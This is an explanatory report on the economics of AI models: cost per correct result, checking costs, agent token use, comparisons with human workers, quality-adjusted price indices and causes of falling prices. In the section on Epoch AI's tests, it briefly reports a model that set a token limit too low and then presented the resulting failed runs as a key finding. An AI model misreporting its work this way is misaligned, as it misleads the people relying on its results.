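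The saving was smaller on work closer to an ordinary job. Erol and colleagues tested models on 16 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, which they estimated would cost $2.06 each in human labour. By January 2025, the frontier cost was $0.73 per task.

### When another attempt does not help

The formula applies when every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. That is a reasonable assumption for repeated attempts at one problem, because a model's answers vary at random. But the formula can underestimate the attempts needed when a buyer applies a benchmark average to a new problem. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at half its tasks and in 20% at the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives two attempts per correct result. But the easy tasks need an average of 1.25 attempts and the hard ones need five, for an overall average of 3.1.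 A failure also makes it more likely that the task is a hard one, so after one failure the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 50% to 32%.

Coding agents tend to fail on the same tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All eight models solved the same 230 tasks, and all eight failed the same 100. If each model had failed 40% of the tasks independently of the others, all eight would have failed together on fewer than one task in 1,000. Retrying one of those 100 tasks or switching to another model is therefore unlikely to help much.

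Failed tasks also cost more. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep searching and retrying because they cannot reliably detect when a task is beyond their ability.

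### The cost of checking

The formula also assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer at no cost, but buyers usually lack the answer key that a benchmark has. Erol and colleagues showed how misleading this assumption can be by having Llama 3.1 8B guess at random on GPQA Diamond. Since a quarter of guesses on four-option questions are right, its cost per correct answer was $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real contender. The guesses are worthless because nobody can pick out the right ones without answering the questions.

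Erol and colleagues note that users can add the cost of checking to the cost of each attempt, though their main results leave it out. The formula becomes:

cost per correct result = (attempt cost + checking cost) ÷ chance of success

If an attempt at a task costs $0.50 and succeeds a quarter of the time, and someone paid $50 an hour spends six minutes checking each attempt, checking adds $5 per attempt. A correct result then costs $5.50 ÷ 0.25 = $22, of which $20 is for checking. At Roodman's average trend, the attempt would become 13 times cheaper in a year, but a correct result would still cost about $20.

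| Attempt cost | Chance of success | Cost per correct result, free checking | Cost per correct result, $5 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 25% | $2.00 | $22.00 |
| $0.04 (13 times cheaper) | 25% | $0.15 | $20.15 |
| $5.00 (a better model) | 75% | $6.67 | $13.33 |

The last row shows why a buyer may sensibly choose an expensive model. At ten times the original price per attempt, the better model is worth buying if each check costs $5, but not if checking is free.

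The example assumes a perfect checker. If the checker accepts one in ten wrong answers and the success rate is 25%, then 100 attempts produce 25 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones that pass the check, so nearly a quarter of the accepted results are wrong. More careful checking would catch more of these errors, but it would cost more.

By contrast, when a model writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a program verifies every step, so a failed attempt wastes only computer time. If a check costs one cent, the result in the example costs $2.04, and a 13-fold fall in the attempt cost brings it down to $0.19. The buyer gets nearly the full benefit of cheaper AI. A person must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but only once per problem.

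Programs can check some office work too. In Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, agents work with customer records, inboxes and calendars, and a program checks the final state of that data against fixed criteria. The top-ranked model scores 56% at $1.69 a task, and the second scores 54% at $0.88. If the score is the share of tasks completed, a completed task costs $3.00 with the first model and $1.62 with the second. But Zapier had to write the criteria before the test. A company that gives an agent a new job must write its own criteria or have someone inspect the result.

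Another AI system can do some of the checking, but that also uses tokens. In ChatDev, a system in which several AI agents write software together, code review used 59.4% of all tokens, according to a study cited in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026).

### Why agents' costs are hard to predict

The cost of an attempt is uncertain when an agent works through a long task. *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that token use grows with both the number of steps and the length of the history, because the model rereads the whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 30-step job produces 60,000 tokens of text, but the model reads 930,000. At 60 steps it reads 3.7 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading.

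Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest cost at every stage of the work, even though cached tokens are the cheapest kind.

Costs also varied between runs of the same model on the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the model more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* confirmed in separate experiments that input tokens dominate and that token use varies from run to run.

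Neither developers' time estimates nor models' own forecasts predicted token use well. Developers' ratings of how long a task would take correlated only modestly with the tokens agents used on it (rank correlation 0.32). Among tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own token use in advance, the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

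There may be cheaper ways to forecast the cost of a new task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) did so with an inexpensive trial probe, and found that more careful instructions could substantially reduce spending on some tasks. Bai and colleagues' token counts are dated because the models they tested are no longer the newest, but the amount of text read grows in the same way for any agent that resends its history.

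All this makes list prices a poor guide to the cost of agents. Moon reports that the price reversals Chen and colleagues found in agent tasks came partly from extra steps and longer histories, not only from reasoning tokens. Moon also notes that Chen and colleagues analysed cost separately from quality. A model that costs more than its list price suggests could therefore still be cheaper per correct result.

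Even direct measurements can give different results. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two conflicting cost comparisons of those models and attributes the discrepancy to differences in prompts, effort settings, use of caching and the software that ran the agents.

A newer version of a model can also cost more per task despite lower list prices. Claude Fable 5.2's list prices are 20% below those of Fable 5.1. Yet *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it averaged $26.54 a task on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with the $7.63 that the firm reported for Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5.2 also scored higher, and some of the difference may reflect changes to the index. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task, which token prices don't reflect.

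For the longest tasks, a buyer may be able to afford only one attempt. In MirrorCode, a test described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models must rebuild existing programs without access to the source code. A single run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Cost per correct result is an average over many attempts, so it is much more useful to a company that runs thousands of small jobs than to someone deciding whether to risk that much money and time on one run that may fail.

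### Comparison with human labour

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed price comparison with human workers. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. On the 220 tasks used for the comparison, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at the occupation's median wage. GPT-5 did each task for about $0.76, or 474 times less. But checking its work took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86, and that work beat the human expert's only 39% of the time.

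Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost of two ways of using the model. In the first, an expert reviews one attempt and does the whole task from scratch if the attempt is not good enough:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

In the second approach, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The extended formula from the checking example gives a cost of ($0.76 + $86) ÷ 0.39, or about $222. The table shows the cost of paying an expert to do the task unaided divided by the cost of each approach, so a figure below 1 means using AI costs more.

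| Model | Success rate | Attempt cost only | One attempt, then the expert | Retry until good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o has by far the largest price advantage, but it is the only model that costs more than it saves. A single attempt saves money only if the success rate exceeds the combined cost of the attempt and review divided by the cost of the expert's work. For GPT-5, that threshold is 24%. Cutting GPT-5's price 13-fold would lower the cost of retrying only from $222 to $221.

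Higher success rates help much more. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* reports a top GDPval score of 74% in February 2026. If the costs of attempts and reviews stayed the same, that rate would reduce the one-attempt cost to about $181 and the retry cost to $117. But even if the model were free and always succeeded, employers would still pay $86 for review, so the total could fall only about fourfold. To save more, they would have to review the work faster or trust the model enough to check only some of it.

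Some of GDPval's omissions make AI look worse than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of reviewing the human expert's work, although employers commonly review it, and they assume that the expert never fails. They also count any deliverable that loses to the expert's as a failure. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker.

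Other omissions from the calculation favour AI, including the damage from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of everything it produced. If reviewers missed all of these catastrophic failures and each cost $10,000, the average loss would be about $180 a task, twice the cost of the review. Reviewers could miss such errors, since two experts comparing the same work agreed only 71% of the time. The tasks also came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when it had to work out the context from shorter prompts.

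Later tests use different tasks and standards. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average, according to Epoch AI. Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. That is about $23 an hour, or nearly $700 for a 29-hour project. The best system in February 2026 succeeded on 4% of projects, so trying AI first would have saved money only if each attempt and its review together cost less than about $27.

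That success rate is already out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of the projects. A project counts as a success only if human evaluators judge the work to be at least as good as the paid professional's. The success rate does not account for the cost of the AI attempts or the time a client would spend sorting good work from bad.

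In February, the best models scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks that take people about two hours. An AI system grades the work against a list of requirements, which is cheap but doesn't show whether an employer would accept the result. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) instead asked workers to judge AI output on more than 3,000 tasks from their own occupations. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% to 65% by late 2025. These figures cover only text-based work and don't include costs.

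### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the first round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee's work.

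If no attempt ever meets the standard, the cost per correct result is infinite at any token price. But a person can still repair a flawed draft, and using AI saves money if the attempt, review and repair together cost less than doing the job from scratch. A score of 65% is not enough to tell whether they do, because the unmet requirements may be the ones that take longest to fix. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee would have to notice the error and rerun the experiment to avoid reporting a false result.

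Epoch's published results do not compare the cost of the models with staff pay, and they reflect the work and standards of one research organisation. The choice of tasks also makes AI look less useful to Epoch than it is, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

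## Price indices that adjust for quality

A buyer with a particular job can look for the cheapest model that does it, but a statistical agency has to summarise prices across a whole market, including expensive models and old ones that few people still use. The agency needs this summary to work out how much people bought from how much they spent. If a country's spending on AI doubles in a year while prices stay level, the country has bought twice as much. If prices fall by 40% over the same year, it has bought more than three times as much (2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.3). An agency that misses the fall in prices will therefore understate growth and overstate inflation.

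Agencies usually measure prices by following the same products from month to month. That works poorly for AI, where most of the improvement comes from new products.

### Three models in two years

Suppose a company launches one model a year and keeps the old ones on sale. Each model costs $10 per million tokens at launch and gets 50 cents cheaper every year. Each scores one point higher than the last on some capability scale.

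| Model | Capability | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | $10.00 | $9.50 | $9.00 |
| B | 2 points | – | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| C | 3 points | – | – | $10.00 |

A matched-model index compares each product's price only with its own earlier price. In the first year it covers only model A, which became 5% cheaper. In the second it covers A and B, which each became about 5% cheaper, so the index falls by about 10% over the two years. A new model has no earlier price, so it doesn't affect the index in the year it arrives, and the index never reflects that $10 now buys a much better model.

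A hedonic index puts a value on the improvement by using a regression to estimate how much more a better model costs than a worse one on the same date. Suppose that, across the rest of the market, each extra point doubles the price. Model B at $10 is then equivalent to a one-point model at $5, and model C to one at $2.50. The average adjusted price (a geometric mean) falls 53%, from $10 to $6.89 and then to $4.75.

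That result depends heavily on how much each point adds to the price. If each point raised the price by 41% instead of doubling it, the hedonic index for the same three models would fall by 33%. If better models cost no more than worse ones, the index would fall by only 5%, less than the matched-model index does.

Agencies trust matched models because competition should force a seller to discount an old version when a better one comes out, as Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*. Model A would have to drop to about $5 when B arrived, and the matched-model index would capture the improvement through that drop. The argument fails if sellers don't cut the prices of old versions. Zhu notes that this happened with microprocessors, where the official index understated the fall in prices once the prices of existing chips stopped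 changing.

### An index built on benchmark scores

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, applied both methods to AI models sold to developers. The November 2026 version of the study uses 21,024 posted prices, nearly all from archived web pages, for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Each price is a weighted average of the input and output rates, with input given three times the weight of output.

The measure of quality comes from 4,605 scores that 782 models earned on 64 benchmarks. No benchmark covers every model, so the study estimates a single capability number, θ, for each model, along with a difficulty d and a slope a for each benchmark:

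logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

A model whose capability (θ) equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. For GPQA Diamond, Zhu set the slope to 1 and the difficulty to 0, so a model with θ = 0 should score 50% and one with θ = 1 should score 73%. Ten anchor benchmarks, used to test both older and newer models, keep the scale consistent over time.

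The index then comes from a regression of log price on capability and month:

ln(price) = α + β × θ + δ(month) + error

The coefficient β, or price gradient, measures how much more a better model costs. The month effects δ, which form the index, measure how prices changed at a given level of capability. Because the gradient can change, Zhu ran the regression on 13 months of data at a time, kept only the change between the last two months, and joined those changes together. The main results cover the 496 models that had both prices and usable scores.

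From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The hedonic index fell 40% a year (0.51 in logs, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). On the central estimate, an agency that followed matched models would have missed 86% of the log decline. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logs, so better models account for the entire fall in the hedonic index, contributing 0.58 a year.

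Half of the fall came in two months. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data. In September, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, were added, and GPT-5 nano alone accounted for 43% of that month's drop. In both months, price changes on models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.2%. A matched-model index misses the decline because sellers mostly left the prices of existing models unchanged.

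Between January and July 2026, the index rose by a central estimate of 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The 40% annual decline is therefore an average of a steep fall in 2025 and no clear change afterwards, so projecting it forward would be risky. Starting the calculation one month later, after the February 2025 drop, lowers the annual decline to about 35%, or 1.54-fold.

The end date affects the result even more. The study's first version ran to August 2026 and reported that prices fell 2.1-fold a year (0.73 in logs). But the August prices came from live web pages, which listed different products from the archived ones. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the August drop reflected the change of source and ended the main series in July, overriding a rule set before the August figures were examined.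 The decision seems right, and the paper reports both results, but the index now leaves out nearly all the effect of OpenAI's 80% price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July.

### When test questions leak

A hedonic index is only as accurate as its measure of quality. If a model's training data included a benchmark's questions, a problem known as contamination, the model will score higher than its ability warrants, and the index will count some of that excess as an improvement in the product.

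The cleanest check for contamination is to compare models released before a benchmark, which could not have trained on it, with models released later. Zhu could not do this for seven of the ten anchors because nearly all the models in the data are newer than those benchmarks. Zhu instead compared models from different release years, controlling for overall capability. On six of the nine anchors with enough data, scores differed by release year in ways that capability did not explain. The six include MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which many of the estimates based on fixed scores use. Contamination would produce these differences, but models from different years also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that questions leaked.

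Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales, but the measured fall in price changed much more. The table shows the yearly decline under three ways of handling uncertainty about each model's capability, with log rates in brackets.

| Treatment of capability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the six suspects |
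|---|---|---|
| Draw repeatedly from the range of plausible values (the planned method) | 1.67-fold (0.51) | 1.40-fold (0.34) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 2.12-fold (0.75) | 1.42-fold (0.35) |
| Treat each estimate as exact | 2.44-fold (0.89) | 1.46-fold (0.38) |

In the bottom two rows, removing the suspect benchmarks cuts the log rate by more than half. This can happen even when the ranking stays the same, because a price index depends on the distances between models, which a ranking doesn't measure. In the three-model example, models A, B and C keep their order whether a point doubles the price or raises it by 41%, but the index falls by 53% in one case and 33% in the other.

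In the real data, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations on both the full scale and the reduced scale, which omits the six benchmarks. But the estimated value of that improvement depended on the scale. With capability estimates treated as exact, the median price gradient was 1.00 on the full scale and 0.48 on the reduced scale. Over the period, the extra cost of a better model shrank on the full scale but grew on the reduced scale.

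The evidence is weaker under the method Zhu planned in advance, where the log rate drops by only 0.17 and the interval for that drop includes zero. But this method draws its plausible values without using price information, which weakens the estimated link between price and capability. The weaker link makes the method less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks and helps explain why it gives the slowest decline with all ten anchors. The data do not show which treatment is correct or that the four remaining anchors are free of contamination.

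The size of the price fall is therefore more uncertain than any single interval shows. Central estimates range from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year, and two of the three intervals estimated without the suspect benchmarks include the possibility that prices did not fall. In all six versions, though, the central estimate of the hedonic rate is at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate, measured in logs.

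Contamination affects studies of fixed scores differently because they depend only on whether a model reaches the required score, not on distances along a scale. But one cheap model with an inflated score can set the measured price of reaching that score, which is why Epoch AI's results depended so much on Phi 4.

### The price of a completed task

All these rates are per token. Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The first version of the paper reported a result for this index, but the November version withdrew that result because the data do not establish it.

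The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to assume that each model used the same number of tokens in every earlier month, and two-thirds of the data rest on that assumption. Three versions of the index, which start in different months, give an annual rise of 1.4-fold, an annual rise of 2.2-fold and an annual fall of 1.6-fold. All three intervals include no change, so the data are compatible with either a rise or a fall.

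### Official statistics

The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes its own index. Its *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (2025) reports that quality-adjusted AI prices fell by an average of 80% in two years. Zhu dates the fall to between March 2023 and January 2025, which works out to about 2.4-fold a year (0.88 in logs). The index covers image and audio models as well as language models, so it needs several measures of quality. According to *AIKoD data*, the OECD rates speech-recognition models by the share of words they get wrong, and image models by an Elo rating, a type of score best known from chess.

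The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that quality-adjusted prices for language models alone fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. That is within Zhu's range of estimates. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two indices measure quality differently, but they also cover different periods.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the US consumer price index, tracks matched products and does not adjust software prices for quality. Until September 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used the same series, "computer software and accessories", in its own measure of consumer prices. The series had fallen by about 5% a year for 25 years, but it rose about 20% from November 2025 to March 2026, an annual rate of 73%. The Richmond Fed's *AI imprint on prices and inflation* reports a 14.5% rise over the year to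 May 2026, the largest since the series began in 1977.

Some of the increase came from flash drives, which are included in the series. Barbarino and colleagues found that these had become about 70% more expensive since November as data centres bought up memory chips. But they estimated that software prices had also risen, at an annual rate of about 74%, and they tested how much of that rise better AI might offset. They compared successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on a wide range of benchmarks and found an average improvement of 39.4% over roughly those four months. Quality-adjusted software prices rose at an annual rate of 31% if a quarter of that improvement carried over into consumer software, and hardly rose if half of it did.

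This only illustrates how large the error could be, since nobody knows what share of the improvement consumers received. A percentage gain in test scores is also an odd measure of value. Going from 10% to 20% on a test is a 100% improvement, while going from 80% to 90% is a 12.5% improvement, and neither figure measures what the improvement is worth to a buyer. The experimental measures proposed in Brookings' *Counting AI* would have the same problem because, as Zhu describes them, they would use benchmark scores to adjust software prices.

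BEA changed its method in the annual update of 30 September 2026. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) describes a new index that combines the consumer software series with producer prices for video games and web hosting. The new index should match the products in the category more closely, but the announcement mentions no adjustment for quality. These official series cover software that households buy, not the tokens that developers buy, so they cannot be used to check Zhu's index.

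### From 40% a year to thirteenfold

Work that costs $1 today would cost 60 cents in a year at Zhu's central rate, and 8 cents at the 13-fold rate that Roodman reported for Epoch AI. On a log scale, the second rate is five times the first. The table ranks the main estimates by speed.

| Measure | Period | Fall per year | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold | 0.07 |
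| Zhu, cheapest listing above median capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6-fold | 0.46 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.67-fold | 0.51 |
| OECD, language models | January 2024 to April 2026 | about 2-fold | 0.7 |
| Zhu, cheapest listing in the top quarter | January 2025 to July 2026 | 2.3-fold | 0.84 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond, all models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.8-fold | 1.34 |
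| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond, frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold | 1.67 |
| Zhu, hedonic index of 56 models with usage data | 2025 | 7-fold | 1.94 |
| Roodman, average | 2023 to mid-2026 | 13-fold | 2.56 |
| Zhu, the same 56 models, weighted by use | 2025 | 22-fold | 3.07 |

The obvious explanation is that Roodman tracked the lowest price for reaching a given score, while a hedonic index averages over the whole market. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a rival in the three-model example starts selling a one-point model for $1 at the end of the second year. The cheapest one-point model now costs 90% less than at the start. The hedonic index, with each point still doubling the price, has fallen by 68%, and the matched-model index is still down by only 10%.

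This explains less of the gap than one might expect. Zhu tracked the cheapest listing above each of two fixed levels of capability, and the price fell 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Both levels are based on the models on sale in January 2025. Only 14 of those models cleared the lower level and seven the higher, so these rates are imprecise. Gundlach and colleagues also found only a modest difference between frontier models and all models.

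How much people use each model may matter more. Zhu's main index gives every model the same weight, regardless of use. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many providers, has 2025 usage figures for 56 models. Prices for this group fell 7-fold a year when models were weighted equally and 22-fold when they were weighted by use. The intervals are very wide, at about 3-fold to 16-fold and 5-fold to 58-fold respectively. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually quick to switch to a better deal. Still, the result suggests that the price of a typical token fell considerably faster than the price of a typical listing.

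The two estimates also cover different periods. Roodman's average begins in 2023, so it includes the steep early falls, while Zhu's series starts in 2025 and includes seven months with no decline. Roodman's average also gives weight to newly reached scores, whose prices fall fastest. For scores that models first reached two years earlier, Roodman's rate drops to 4.7-fold a year, which closes almost half of the gap between the two estimates on a log scale.

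Pricing whole tasks instead of tokens could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether newer models need fewer or more tokens to reach the same score. The Epoch AI study captures changes in token use that an index of token prices misses. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch data, too few to determine whether token use rose or fell.

Zhu's index uses list prices, which leave out discounts for large customers, batch processing and reused text. The studies of fixed scores also rely mainly on list prices. If discounts grew, the prices buyers paid fell faster than these studies report, but this would do little to explain why the studies disagree.

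The prices of Zhu's cheapest capable listings fell 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the cheapest runs of GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year over a largely overlapping period. Differences in token use and in the capability levels chosen may explain the gap, but showing that would require applying both methods to the same models in the same months. It is also unclear why Zhu's index stopped falling in early 2026, given that CatalystNeuro reported a 30-fold fall in the cost of an Intelligence Index task over the year to August. Much of that fall may have come before January or after July. Monthly measurements of token use, which Zhu recommends, and better data on which models people buy and what they pay would help settle both questions.

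## Why a given level of performance gets cheaper

The price of an answer from an AI model is the product of four things:

price = tokens × computation per token × cost of computation × mark-up

The price of an answer depends on the number of tokens it uses, the computation per token, the cost of that computation, and the provider's mark-up (its price divided by its cost). A fall in any of the four lowers the price, and the effects multiply. If a new model needs half the tokens and a third of the computation per token, and runs on chips that do 1.4 times as much work per dollar, the price of the same answer falls by a factor of 8.4 (2 × 3 × 1.4), assuming the mark-up stays the same.

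### Cheaper computing

Chips improve more slowly than AI prices fall. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. At that pace, better chips alone would take nearly eight years to produce the 13-fold price drop that Roodman measured in one year.

Raw arithmetic speed understates the gain from newer chips. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, because newer chips have better memory and faster links to one another.

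Better chips also don't guarantee lower prices for rented computing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's share-offering prospectus attributes much of a quarterly loss to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. In *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) also describes computing prices as rising. In 2026, then, scarcity was pushing prices up even as chips improved, at least for buyers who needed capacity at short notice.

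### Smaller models and sparser ones

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a smaller model that performs equally well costs proportionately less to run. Developers get the same performance from smaller models by training them longer, using better data, and distilling larger models, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's output.

*Densing Law of LLMs*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, measures how capable a model is for its size with a ratio called capability density. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 2. The highest density doubled about every three months, a 16-fold increase per year, while the price of a given level of performance halved every 2.6 months, falling by a factor of 24.5 per year. On those figures, density accounts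 for nearly nine-tenths of the price decline, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Factual recall is an important exception to this trend, because developers have learned to fit more reasoning into a small model but not more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If density had grown for facts as it had for reasoning, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

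A cheap model that matches an old, large one at mathematics may therefore contain far fewer facts. It can look up the rest, but each web search costs a cent at OpenAI's rates, 25 times the price of an answer from GPT-5.6 Luna in Roodman and Bye's example.

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation in another way, by dividing much of its network into parts called experts and sending each token through only a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses about 12.9 billion for any one token, so it does just over a quarter of the arithmetic of an ordinary ("dense") model of its size, though it still needs enough memory for all 47 billion. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the open-weight cost-performance frontier at medium and high cost, while dense models were better value at the lowest scores. They caution that the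 mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

### Serving software and token use

The same model on the same chip can cost very different amounts to run. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that a cloud chip answering 64 queries at once got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy from each joule of energy as one answering a single query. The chip fetches the model's parameters once for the whole batch instead of once per query. According to Tom's Hardware, large batches make the best use of a chip, but providers must balance that efficiency against speed for each user.

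Providers also save money by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each step down in precision, to as little as 4 bits, cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Sending easy queries to small models also saves money. In their simulation of 80 million queries, a router with 80% accuracy cut costs by 59% compared with sending every query to one large model.

Token use is the one factor that has often raised the cost of a given level of performance. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 used extra tokens, which offset part of the fall in token prices. Developers can train a model to reach an answer with fewer tokens, as GPT-6 Astra's low token use suggests.

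### Competition

Sellers have to accept a smaller mark-up when rivals offer an equivalent product. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that the price of open-weight models limits what anyone can charge for similar work, even if few customers use those models. That limit is weaker for the highest-performing models. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the GPQA Diamond frontier in November 2025, while closed models had the best scores.

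Their data also include a likely case of falling mark-ups. The price of scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly, but there was no similar drop among open-weight models. A technical advance should have soon reached both groups, so sellers of closed models probably cut their margins.

Price cuts have had a modest effect at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue would otherwise have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so the average customer's bill was 3.4% lower than it would have been. By comparison, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by an average of 47% a quarter in Roodman's data. Most of that saving goes to buyers who switch to a cheaper model, and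 Anthropic's figure doesn't count customers who leave for a rival.

### Dividing up the decline

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause contributed between April 2024 and November 2025. They first calculated the yearly fall in the cost of a given score among frontier models, then repeated the calculation for open-weight models alone. They reasoned that competition among hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model close to cost, so any fall should reflect technology. They attributed the gap between closed and open models to competition, then divided the open-weight rate by the yearly improvement in hardware and attributed the remainder to algorithms. "Algorithms" here includes better data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and everything else apart from hardware and profit margins.

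| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Competition (first row ÷ second row) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (second row ÷ hardware) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |

The brackets give 90% intervals. On a log scale, algorithms account for 70% of the fall in cost in science and competition for 9%. In mathematics, algorithms account for 48% and competition for 37%.

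The assumption that open-weight prices are close to cost is untested, and Wani and colleagues' calculation that cloud prices are at least double server costs casts doubt on it. A high but steady mark-up would not affect the trend. But if mark-ups on open-weight models halved over the 19 months of data, that would explain a 1.55-fold fall in prices per year, and the fall attributed to algorithms would shrink from 3.2-fold to 2.1-fold per year.

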